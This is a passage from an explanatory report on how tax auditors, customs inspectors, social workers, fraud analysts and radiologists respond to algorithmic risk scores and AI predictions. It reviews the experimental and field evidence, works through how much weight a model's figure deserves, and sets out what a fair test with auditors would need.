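Auditors who inherited the charts were half as likely to want more testing as those who had helped develop them. In the second column, the difference between these two groups falls just short of significance. The memo more than doubled the share who would follow up or report the warning sign, but the rise from 26% to 34% in the first column could easily be due to chance. In NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, Brazel calls the 34% "substantially better", a stronger claim than the statistics in the 2023 draft support. The memo worked mainly on auditors who scored high on a test of empathy. Among them, 55% would follow up or report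 the sign with the memo and 11% without it, compared with 38% and 33% of the others.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the warning sign or in how reliable they thought the charts were, but the auditors who had inherited the charts were less inclined to act on what they saw. Li and colleagues attribute this to psychological ownership, the feeling that a test is one's own and that one is responsible for its results. On a scale from 0 to 10, auditors who had helped develop the charts rated their feeling of ownership at 4.7 on average, and those who had inherited them rated it at 3.6.

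This shows auditors leaving a useful result unused, but it is not algorithm aversion, because Sam is a person and no group received the same charts from a machine. Tax auditors who receive PACC's hints are in much the same position as Sam's colleagues, so a note on how the data scientists built a rule might help, even if it did not explain the suspicion any better.

In another group, which had the same data but no charts, 53% of auditors would follow up or report the warning sign, compared with 21% of those who had inherited charts from a colleague. The group without charts also spent 42% more time on the data than the auditors who had helped develop the charts. Most groups had only about 35 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the auditors with inherited charts were still less likely to act than those with none. People who fear that advance information weakens an audit could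 also cite this result, because the auditors did worse with inherited charts even though the charts did not mislead them.

### The audits that Senegal's inspectors did not carry out

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence comes from Senegal, where tax inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, report that audits on the algorithm's list were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion than audits the inspectors chose. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Neglect of the algorithm's list may explain some of the gap in detected evasion, because audits that did not take place could not detect any.

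These figures are revised from the 18 points and 89% that Bachas and colleagues gave in an earlier version of the paper. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer had reported that both halves of the programme detected a similar amount of evasion, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. The estimate of how many audits went ahead is the safer finding, because it has barely changed since the earlier version of the paper, while the estimate of evasion has changed a great deal. In a World Bank review of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text, which checks the calculations but not the choices behind them.

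The 17-point gap may reflect algorithm aversion, or the inspectors may have known things about the firms that were missing from the data. According to Brockmeyer, the observable features of the cases cannot explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. Bachas and colleagues consider their results consistent with expert inspectors doing a complex task with poor data, and estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. If so, the inspectors may have been right to give the algorithm's weaker cases the lowest priority.

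Officials of the same tax administration did much worse against an algorithm when the task was to value property. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compares ways of valuing property for tax in Dakar, using professional assessors' values as the benchmark. An algorithm that used the officials' notes on each building reduced the gap between taxed and market value by 45%, compared with the officials' own judgment. An algorithm that didn't use the notes reduced it by 56%, doing better because officials had entered some details wrongly. The officials supported using an algorithm for this task, so they did not object to algorithms on principle.

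Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to what the designers of each algorithm knew. The designers could fit the property algorithm to 4,916 values from assessors. Nobody could observe in advance which firms were evading tax, so the audit algorithm was closer to a risk score based on international best practice. PACC's classifiers fall between the two, since they learn from past audits, which can be wrong. A low acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of bias until somebody has checked how good the model is.

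The Senegal experiment was also about which firms to audit. It did not test how inspectors use a highlighted area or a predicted amount once the audit has begun. Researchers have come closer to an Austrian tax auditor's situation by giving customs inspectors in Madagascar hints on individual cases, and in experiments that show risk scores to civil servants.

### Discounting a figure and missing an error

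The experiments on AI advice to auditors were much better suited to detecting too little reliance than too much, because the audit firm vouched for its system or specialist and the case gave the auditors little reason to think the advice was wrong. To observe errors of commission, researchers would have to include cases in which the model is wrong and the file contains evidence of the error. Comparing a machine with a human specialist also doesn't establish how much auditors should rely on either. The rough weights of 0.71 and 0.40 in the bank case show that auditors treated the two sources differently, but the right weight could be either or neither, so some auditors may have trusted the specialists too much.

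The incentives also differ from those in a tax office. In the bank case, accepting the AI system's evidence meant telling a client that its profits were overstated, and discounting it meant less argument with the client. For a tax auditor, accepting the model's figure is usually easier. So even if auditors of company accounts tend to discount model output, tax auditors may tend to accept it.

Most participants were also experienced, and experienced auditors may discount a model that beginners in the same office follow. Ulla and Commerford collected their auditors' answers during 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and auditors who now use AI every day may react differently. The newer experiments by Peecher and colleagues suggest the aversion has not disappeared, at least among experienced auditors who have just been thinking about their weakest skills.

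The most important gap concerns errors of omission. An auditor can discount a model's prediction about one account and still miss an error in another because the model did not flag it. Suppose PACC highlights a firm's payroll and predicts a back payment of €50,000. The auditor distrusts the figure, spends two days on the payroll and concludes that the firm owes €15,000. By the usual measures this looks like algorithm aversion, because the model had little influence on the amount. But it greatly influenced where the auditor looked. With that time spent, the auditor never opens the repairs account, where the owner has booked the renovation of a private house.

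The experiments with the bank, the patent, the warranty costs and the discount rate could not have detected this. In each, the researchers gave auditors one disputed estimate and measured how they judged it, with no other error in the file for them to find or miss. Li and colleagues gave their auditors more to look through, but the only warning sign was in the charts themselves. None of the researchers counted both faults in the same auditors, so the claim that disregard is more common remains unproven.

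The two faults also need different measures. A general warning to distrust the model would make auditors give its figure less weight, whether or not the figure is accurate, and would not get them to open the repairs account. A full-scope review should get them to open it without requiring them to trust the figure any less.

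## The view that advance information improves audits

An accurate hint is most valuable to an auditor who can't check everything. The invented office again has 100 files of ten areas each, and the flagged areas contain 60 of the 100 errors. Suppose each auditor has time to examine only two areas per file but catches every error in them. Auditors who follow the two flags find 60 errors. Auditors who choose two areas at random find about 20, because one area in ten contains an error. If experience makes them twice as good as chance, they find 40, so an office that withholds the flags to keep its auditors independent finds 20 fewer errors. If the auditors had time to examine all ten areas, they would find all 100 errors with or without the flags.

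If a prediction is good, an auditor who moves toward it is often responding correctly to evidence. An office that wants to know whether its auditors rely too much on a model therefore has to work out how much they should rely on it.

### Following advice without being biased

The economist Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to treating every move toward a model's answer as a bias. In the classic anchoring experiment, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. Any influence the wheel had was a mistake because its number was irrelevant to the question, whereas a model's prediction usually contains information about the case.

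Collins's main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told the workers that an AI system was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. In the main task of the second experiment, its accuracy was around 60%. On the cases it got wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who did not, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harm from anchoring bias.

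Collins replies that the workers could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the AI completely on those cases, which was too much to expect after the researchers had vouched for it. On the cases the AI got right, workers who saw its predictions did much better. Measures that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

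A tax office could make the same mistake by reviewing only the cases in which its model was wrong. Auditors who give the model any weight will look worse on those cases than auditors who never saw its output. But even if Collins's objection is sound, taxpayers can still be harmed. If the office tells auditors that a model is 85% accurate when it is only 60% accurate, an auditor may reason sensibly from that figure and still send out a wrong bill. The remedy is then to correct the claim about the model, since training the auditor to resist anchoring wouldn't address the cause.

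Collins also thinks that people more often move too little toward the model's output than too far. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This supports his view only when the model is the better of the two, since the shortfall then suggests that people relied on it too little. If the person is better, it suggests that they relied on it too much. Collins has in mind statistical tasks, where the model usually does better, but a tax auditor can also inspect invoices and question the owner, and may know a good deal that the model does not.

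### How much weight a model's figure deserves

For predicted amounts, statistics provides a benchmark for the weight of advice. It applies to two estimates that are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and independent, meaning that the error in one gives no clue to the error in the other. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how large the errors typically are. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the model this weight:

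correct weight on the model = model's precision ÷ (auditor's precision + model's precision)

Suppose an auditor estimates the unpaid tax at €20,000, with a standard deviation of €10,000, and the model predicts €50,000, with a standard deviation of €20,000. In thousands of euros, the variances are 100 and 400, so the precisions are 0.01 and 0.0025. The correct weight on the model is 0.0025 ÷ 0.0125 = 0.2, and the correct figure is €20,000 + 0.2 × €30,000 = €26,000. An auditor who settles on €38,000 has given the model a weight of 0.6, three times the correct weight.

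| Weight on the model | Final figure | Standard deviation of the final figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| 0.2 | €26,000 | €8,900 |
| 0.4 | €32,000 | €10,000 |
| 0.6 | €38,000 | €12,600 |
| 1 | €50,000 | €20,000 |

The auditor at €38,000 would have done better to ignore the model. An auditor who gives it a weight of 0.3 also overuses it, but still does better than one who never sees its figure. Seeing the figure helps whenever the auditor gives it less than twice the correct weight, so a model can improve estimates even when everybody in an office trusts it somewhat too much.

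If the two standard deviations are swapped, the correct weight becomes 0.8 and the correct figure €44,000, so the auditor who stops at €38,000 has relied on the model too little. A beginner, whose own estimates vary more, should therefore usually rely on the model more than an expert does. This is compatible with the theory of technology dominance, which warns that beginners cannot tell when a system's answer is unreasonable. Beginners may be right to follow the model on average even if they are also the most likely to accept its obvious mistakes.

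To use the benchmark, an office needs to know how large its auditors' errors and its model's errors are. It could have auditors estimate the tax in a sample of files without seeing the model's figure, then compare both estimates with the result of a very thorough audit. If the people doing the thorough audit had seen the model's figure, they might have moved toward it, and the model would look more precise than it is. The comparison would also show whether the model is biased. If its predictions are on average €10,000 too high, the office should first reduce the €50,000 prediction to €40,000, which lowers the correct figure to €24,000.

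### When both figures rest on the same data

An auditor and a model often make the same mistake because they read the same records. If a restaurant has left a month of takings out of its returns, both may underestimate its income. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

The correlation between their errors, written ρ, measures the overlap. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together in exact proportion. If σ_A is the auditor's standard deviation and σ_M the model's, the correct weight becomes:

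correct weight on the model = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_M) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Aσ_M)

With the auditor's standard deviation at €10,000 and the model's at €20,000, the results are:

| Correlation of the errors | Correct weight on the model | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | €26,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | €23,750 |
| 0.5 | 0 | €20,000 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | €12,500 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the model's figure in effect contains the auditor's error plus some of its own, so the auditor learns nothing from it. At 0.75, the model's weight is negative because its error is likely to be an exaggerated version of the auditor's. A model figure far above the auditor's then suggests that both are too high. An office should be wary of acting on a negative weight, because Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang found that, for forecasts in general, estimated weights become very unstable when the forecasts are highly correlated.

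A model is most useful when it uses information the auditor lacks, such as PACC's comparisons with similar firms. But if the predicted amount has already influenced the auditor's first estimate, as it may in Austria, adjusting that estimate toward the prediction counts the same evidence twice.

Even highly trained people have trouble with overlapping evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. For each case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

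The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was highly confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the diagnoses.

A person who combined the evidence correctly would never expect to do worse with more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists used the AI. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The first error alone would only have reduced the benefit, but the second can make a prediction harmful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to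 the AI alone. So the argument that more information can only help holds for an ideal auditor, and an audit office would have to check whether it holds for real ones.

### Price information for customs inspectors

In *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that customs inspectors in Madagascar recorded more fraud when they received better information about individual cases. These inspectors check import declarations and correct the tax due. The most common customs fraud in the country is declaring too low a value for the goods, which an inspector can't discover by opening the container.

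GasyNet, a service provider, gives every declaration a risk score. For about one declaration in 20, its specialists abroad also write a report on what the goods should have cost, based on market prices and similar transactions. Such a report resembles a predicted amount with an explanation, although people write it.

Inspectors receive advice on the most suspicious declarations, so simply comparing declarations with and without advice would exaggerate its effect. Chalendard and colleagues used the fact that, among declarations with the same risk score, the share receiving advice varied between ports and from month to month. They assumed that this share affected the results only through the advice, and several checks supported the assumption. They estimated that advice raised the share of declarations recorded as fraudulent by 21.7 percentage points and the tax collected by 5.2%. Without this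 method, the estimate for fraud would have been 37.5 points. Inspectors recorded fraud in 3.2% of the declarations that came without advice.

Each report cost roughly $250 and brought in about $441 of extra tax, but inspectors took more than twice as long over these declarations. Importers had declared on average 37% less than the recommended values, but the advice led inspectors to raise the declared values by only about 5%.

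The researchers then ran a randomized trial for 14 weeks, from October 2018 to February 2019. Each working day, GasyNet's system randomly picked 24 high-risk declarations. For at least 18 of them, the customs service's own risk unit was supposed to write detailed comments that referred to earlier transactions, suggest a price and tell the inspector what to check. Before the trial, many people regarded the unit as dysfunctional, and it often wrote nothing or copied GasyNet's remarks. During the trial, its comments on the selected declarations were more than twice as long as those on the others and far more likely to mention a price.

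When inspectors had no valuation advice, the detailed comments raised the tax collected by 1% and reported fraud by 3.1 percentage points, about double the rate for similar declarations without them. When inspectors already had it, the comments made no reliable difference, but only 123 such declarations received them, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

The content of the comments seems to have mattered. Comments that included a price, a weight or an earlier transaction raised reported fraud by 4.7 points, while vaguer ones had no effect, although both kinds led inspectors to scan more containers. The risk unit may have written more precise comments on declarations that were already more suspicious, but an analysis that used differences between the unit's three teams to allow for this gave similar results. Chalendard and colleagues also tagged some declarations to tell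 inspectors that their work would be reviewed. The tags led to more scanning but no more reported fraud, so feeling watched probably wasn't the main reason the comments worked. However, a comment that states a price also makes it easier to catch an inspector who ignores it.

The gains were smaller where more money was at stake. When importers had declared half the advised value, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% if the tax at stake was below $10,000, but by only about 10% if it was higher. Tax corrections in the randomized trial followed the same pattern, though the evidence there is weak. Honest inspectors should have been especially careful with the larger sums. Chalendard and colleagues suspect bribery, and in their survey only 23% of inspectors thought their colleagues acted with integrity. Explaining the advice better would not help if an inspector ignores it for a bribe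 rather than out of algorithm aversion.

### More findings and more correct findings

The inspectors who received the information also decided what to record as fraud, so the study cannot show how many of the additional findings were correct. In the randomized trial, inspectors recorded about 32 frauds per 1,000 declarations without detailed comments and about 63 with them. All 31 additional findings may have been real frauds, or 21 may have been real and the other ten errors of commission, in which the inspector accepted a wrong price from the risk unit. The recorded increase would be 3.1 percentage points in both cases. Extra revenue doesn't prove that the findings were correct, because importers also pay incorrect bills.

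The inspectors had incentives to record fraud, because they kept between 5% and 20% of the fines they imposed and the customs service judged them partly on the share of declarations with valuation advice that they found fraudulent. Chalendard and colleagues acknowledge that fraud records may combine "true fraud, extortion, and reporting error", but consider them a reasonable measure because undervaluation is so common in Madagascar that most findings are probably right. In interviews, companies complained about a few inspectors who used the trial to demand bribes, but the researchers found no sign of a widespread change.

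Recorded results can also mislead when officials choose their own cases. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, by three of the researchers, describes such a scheme in Madagascar's main port. The most corrupt inspectors there collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because accomplices had steered the most valuable declarations to them. They therefore looked like the better inspectors, although the treasury lost more money through them.

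To find out how many findings are right, an office could give the files for a random sample of them to a second auditor who has seen neither the advice nor the first auditor's conclusion. The sample should also include some files in which the first auditor found nothing, because otherwise the office would learn about errors of commission but not errors of omission. Successful appeals are a poorer guide, since some taxpayers will pay a small incorrect bill rather than appeal.

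### Risk scores in child protection

Outcomes recorded by someone other than the prompted officials would be better evidence, and a trial in a Colorado county used hospital records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which tested a risk score for the teams of social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county investigates about 30% of these reports, and a team has only minutes to decide on each.

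The score, from 1 to 20, rated a child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The algorithm calculated it mainly from the family's past contact with child protection, without any information about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families to two groups. For one group, the team could look up the score after hearing the caller's account. For the other, the screen showed no score. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The teams did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

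In the paper's latest version, from February 2026, children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that threshold. Grimon and Mills had reported a 29% fall in injury admissions in the August 2025 version, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

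With the score available, the teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the score had been available, though this estimate is imprecise. When they did investigate, the investigator recorded an injury in about 11% of cases with the score available and 6% without it. The investigators did not normally know the score, so a high score is unlikely to have prompted them to see injuries that weren't there.

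Grimon and Mills think the score summarized a long family history and left the teams more time to consider the new allegation. With the score, teams' notes more often mentioned the other children in the family, custody, and whether something had recently changed. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The workers could have looked up nearly all the information behind the score themselves, so it mostly saved them effort. They also had evidence from the allegation that the algorithm did not have. The radiologists had no extra evidence when they and the AI worked from the same X-ray alone.

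The trial tested how officials choose which families to visit, which is closer to selecting companies for audit than to deciding what a company owes. Still, supporters of advance information can point to signs of real improvement in records that the score's users did not write, which the customs study could not provide.

A second trial also found benefits, but the officials responded differently. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) describe a randomized trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, which gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, supervisors placed more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and gave them more services, but little changed for the other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These reports are a less reliable measure than hospital visits because they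 depend on who notices a problem and reports it. In Colorado, hospital visits for injuries fell, but there was no reliable change in the number of new reports.

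## Do risk flags and scores change the verdict?

In the two child protection trials, a risk score changed which families got a visit or a service. An auditor decides at a later stage, with the file already open, whether anything in it is wrong. Of the people researchers have tested a score on, fraud analysts make the most similar decision. They review one suspicious payment at a time and accept or decline it, and the retailer later finds out which payments were fraudulent.

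### The same three analysts, twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 past payments to an online retailer. All had a model score in the uncertain middle range, where the retailer leaves the decision to a person. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the details alone, then 200 with the score, and then 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Three programs each produced the explanations for 300 payments.

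From the details alone, the analysts judged 62% of the payments correctly and took about a minute over each. With the score, they took 45 seconds but judged only 51% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the payments were fraudulent. This drop in accuracy has a p-value of 0.08, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 8 times in 100 if the score had no effect. That meets the lenient threshold that Jesus and colleagues chose, but not the usual one of 0.05. With the explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, though the gain over the score alone could be due to chance.

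With the score, the analysts caught fewer of the frauds (25% instead of 36%) and turned away slightly more of the honest customers (20% instead of 16%), so it did not simply make them more suspicious. They also agreed less often. On payments that all three judged, any two analysts gave the same verdict 63% of the time with the score and 77% without it. Analysts who followed the same score should have agreed more often, so that doesn't seem to be what happened, although Jesus and colleagues warn that the shared set of payments was small.

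*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. The researchers made the task more like the analysts' daily work: only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and the analysts could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. They tested each version of the screen on 500 payments. They also tried two sham explanations, one that listed facts chosen at random and one that listed useless facts, such as the last digits of an internet address.

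| What the analysts saw | Right verdicts (50% fraud) | Time (50% fraud) | Right verdicts (15% fraud) | Time (15% fraud) | Revenue lost (15% fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 9.7–11.6% |

This time the analysts were faster and more accurate with the score, yet the retailer would have lost about as much money. The last column shows the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Amarasinghe and colleagues weighted each mistake by its type and the size of the order. Declining an honest $100 order costs $80, assuming that half of these sales are lost and one customer in ten never comes back. Letting a fraudulent $100 order through costs more, at $300. With the score,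 the analysts declined 12% of the honest orders instead of 19%, but they still caught only 49% of the frauds.

Accuracy is a poor measure of decisions like these. Approving every payment unread would have been correct 85% of the time, more than any accuracy figure in the table, but would have caught no fraud. An auditor who clears every account in a file where most are legitimate would also look accurate.

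The change in the share of fraud doesn't by itself explain why the two experiments had different results. If the analysts in the first experiment had caught frauds and declined honest orders at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the payments from the details alone, the same as in the second experiment. With the score, they would have fallen to about 72%, but in the second experiment accuracy rose to 82%. So the results differ only once the analysts see the score. They may have used it differently when fraud was rarer and they could pass on the doubtful cases. The earlier drop may also have been partly due to chance, since there were 200 payments per stage.

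Both experiments ran the stages in a fixed order, which mixes the effects of practice and fatigue with the effect of the score. In the second, the analysts approved 72% of payments from the details alone, 81% with the score and about 86% with the sham explanations, which came last. Some of the apparent effect of the score may therefore be a slow drift toward approving. Each stage also contained only about 75 frauds, so even a ten-point change in the share caught could have gone undetected.

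The analysts' speed and confidence did change reliably. They said they were sure of 12% of their verdicts when they had only the details and 24% when they had the score, and with the score they passed on fewer than half as many payments to a senior colleague. Explanations raised their confidence by another ten points or more but did not improve their decisions, and two of the three kinds slowed them down by about 15 seconds per payment. Their decisions were about as good with the sham explanations, although they could tell that the information was worse.

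Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, found one reason why an explanation can raise confidence. They studied counsellors at a European public employment agency, who rate newly unemployed people as having a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Every counsellor saw an algorithm's rating and could keep or change it. At three of the six job centres, the screen also showed the facts behind the rating. The counsellors there felt more confident when the explanation named something they themselves considered a strong cause of unemployment. The study did not test whether the more confident ratings were more often right. Similarly, an auditor who believes that restaurants hide cash could feel surer of a finding because the explanation mentions cash, even if the model picked the firm for other reasons.

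### When the score fits a stereotype

This kind of confidence can easily become selective adherence, the habit of following advice when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both selective adherence and automation bias in 1,509 Dutch citizens and 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Each participant played a member of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They read a personnel officer's short evaluation of each teacher and saw a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. Some participants read that the scores came from an algorithm, and others that they came from consultants. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the scores and the evaluations always conflicted.

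Most citizens went by the written evaluation. When the scores came from an algorithm, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 10.5% when the scores came from consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias, but their test defines it as following a machine more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. If a tool is right 95% of the time, ignoring it may well be a bigger mistake than relying on it.

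Everyone did the task with a score, so its effect is hard to isolate. The teacher who came last on neither source, one of three, offers a rough substitute for a group without scores. About 8% of the citizens dismissed her anyway, which suggests that a low score influenced very few people.

In the second of the two experiments with citizens, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname. This is the evidence for selective adherence, and it is weak because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The difference was also no larger when the score came from an algorithm than when it came from a consultant, so people may treat a consultant's advice just as selectively.

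The civil servants answered the same questions in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm that counted nationality as a risk factor. Its staff then checked the flagged applications by hand, as human oversight rules would require, but this did not protect the families. Tens of thousands of them came under suspicion, many of Moroccan, Turkish or Caribbean origin, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were both discriminatory.

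The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). They were also less likely to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score if she had a Moroccan surname (5.0% against 8.3%), the reverse of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains both results. Among civil servants who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small enough to be due to chance. Some participants may also have wanted to look fair, because the panel they answered through was linked to the government. In an office with a recent scandal, staff may discount flags for reasons unrelated to the quality of the current model, and nobody knows how long that lasts.

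Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky accepted a low risk score more readily for white defendants than for Black ones. In a Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that child protection teams without a score investigated Black children much more often than other children at similar risk. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the Black children whose scores were low, with no clear increase in harm. Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

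### Two readings of the same X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between radiologists' estimates and an AI system's shrank by 18% when the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, although their average performance stayed the same. The radiologists also decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests. With the AI, those who had been unsure made fewer wrong recommendations, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong made more. An auditor who would rightly have cleared a file, but then sees a middling risk score, is in the same position as the confident radiologists.

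To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's answers about the same patient with and without the AI's help. They worked with odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and fitted this equation:

log of final odds = *b* × log of the AI's factor + *d* × log of the radiologist's own odds

The AI's factor is how many times more likely its output would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Someone who reasoned perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and would first reduce the AI's factor by whatever their own reading had already covered. The estimate for *b* was 0.26, so the AI got little weight, and the estimate for *d* was 0.87. The equation fitted best when the AI's factor was not reduced for the overlap.

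In an invented case, 20% of patients have the disease, the radiologist's own estimate is also 20%, and the AI's is 60%. The AI has moved the odds from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. If its evidence were entirely new, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 60%. If both had reacted to the same shadow and the AI had nothing to add, the radiologist should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 32%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

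In 21.5% of the readings, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and the diagnoses got worse with the AI. In another 24.7%, it would push them in the right direction without overshooting, and the diagnoses got much better. In the remaining half or so, they got slightly worse. Overall, the gains and losses cancelled out almost exactly. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI even less would have reduced both the harm and the benefit.

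### Scores in real decisions

The verdicts on past payments and old X-rays affected no one. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested scores in a real admissions round at a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

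Where the models disagreed, the scores differed by about two steps on average. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so 0.42 points would mean about a tenth more admissions, and the data don't rule out an increase of a quarter. The officers always saw one of the two scores, so the experiment cannot show how seeing any score affected their decisions.

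Several field studies that Lee and colleagues review also found modest effects. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but made exceptions for young defendants and used the scores less over time. In a randomized trial, Imai and colleagues found that a score for pretrial decisions had little overall effect, though Grimon and Mills point out that the study evaluated only one judge.

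The most useful of these studies on errors of commission, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, looked at calls to a child welfare hotline for which the screen had displayed a wrong score. Workers were less likely to follow the score in these cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They evidently had enough other information to notice that something was wrong. This is encouraging for auditors, who have a whole file to compare with the score. But Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

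A flag in a tax office is also an accusation, and people may be slower to accept an accusation than a reassurance. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes people who tried to detect deception with a model's help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 with a model that scored 0.90 by itself, and 0.57 with a model that scored 0.54. They did worse than the better model alone, but their performance still depended heavily on which model they had.

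### What a fair test with auditors would need

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how a risk score affects the verdicts of tax auditors or benefit investigators. There is slightly more research on people who review computer security alerts, though *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how a model's signals affect these analysts' decisions "scant". *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares four kinds of explanation for security alerts and counts how often people change their first judgment after reading one. This measure would also suit studies of auditors.

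Evidence from other professions suggests that a score is most likely to change an auditor's verdict when the auditor is unsure. The score should help if the model's confidence is high and it uses information the auditor does not have. The danger is greatest when the model's confidence is also low, or when its score is based on the same papers the auditor has just read. Training may partly explain why the Colorado teams did not simply follow the score. Before the trial, they practised on examples where the score was misleading, such as a child with a high score whose new allegation did not amount to abuse under state law.

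To test whether a score makes auditors' verdicts more or less accurate, a researcher would have to know the right answer for every file. Suppose auditors report a problem in 30 of 100 files without a score and in 30 with one. The total would be the same whether the score changed nothing, made ten more verdicts right or made ten more wrong. It could make ten more right by leading auditors to find five real problems they would have missed and to drop five false ones.

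The files would need to include wrong flags and problems that the model missed, about as often as these occur in real work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges with limited capacity, who respond less to a "high risk" prediction when more of their cases carry one. If that holds for auditors, a test with flags on half of the files would underestimate the effect of a rare flag. The researcher should also mix files with and without scores in random order, so that the effect of practice is not mistaken for an effect of the score, and decide beforehand how bad a false claim is compared with a missed fraud. For the retailer, a missed fraud cost nearly four times as much as turning away an honest order of the same size. A tax office might reasonably choose a very different ratio, because the taxpayer bears the cost of a false claim.

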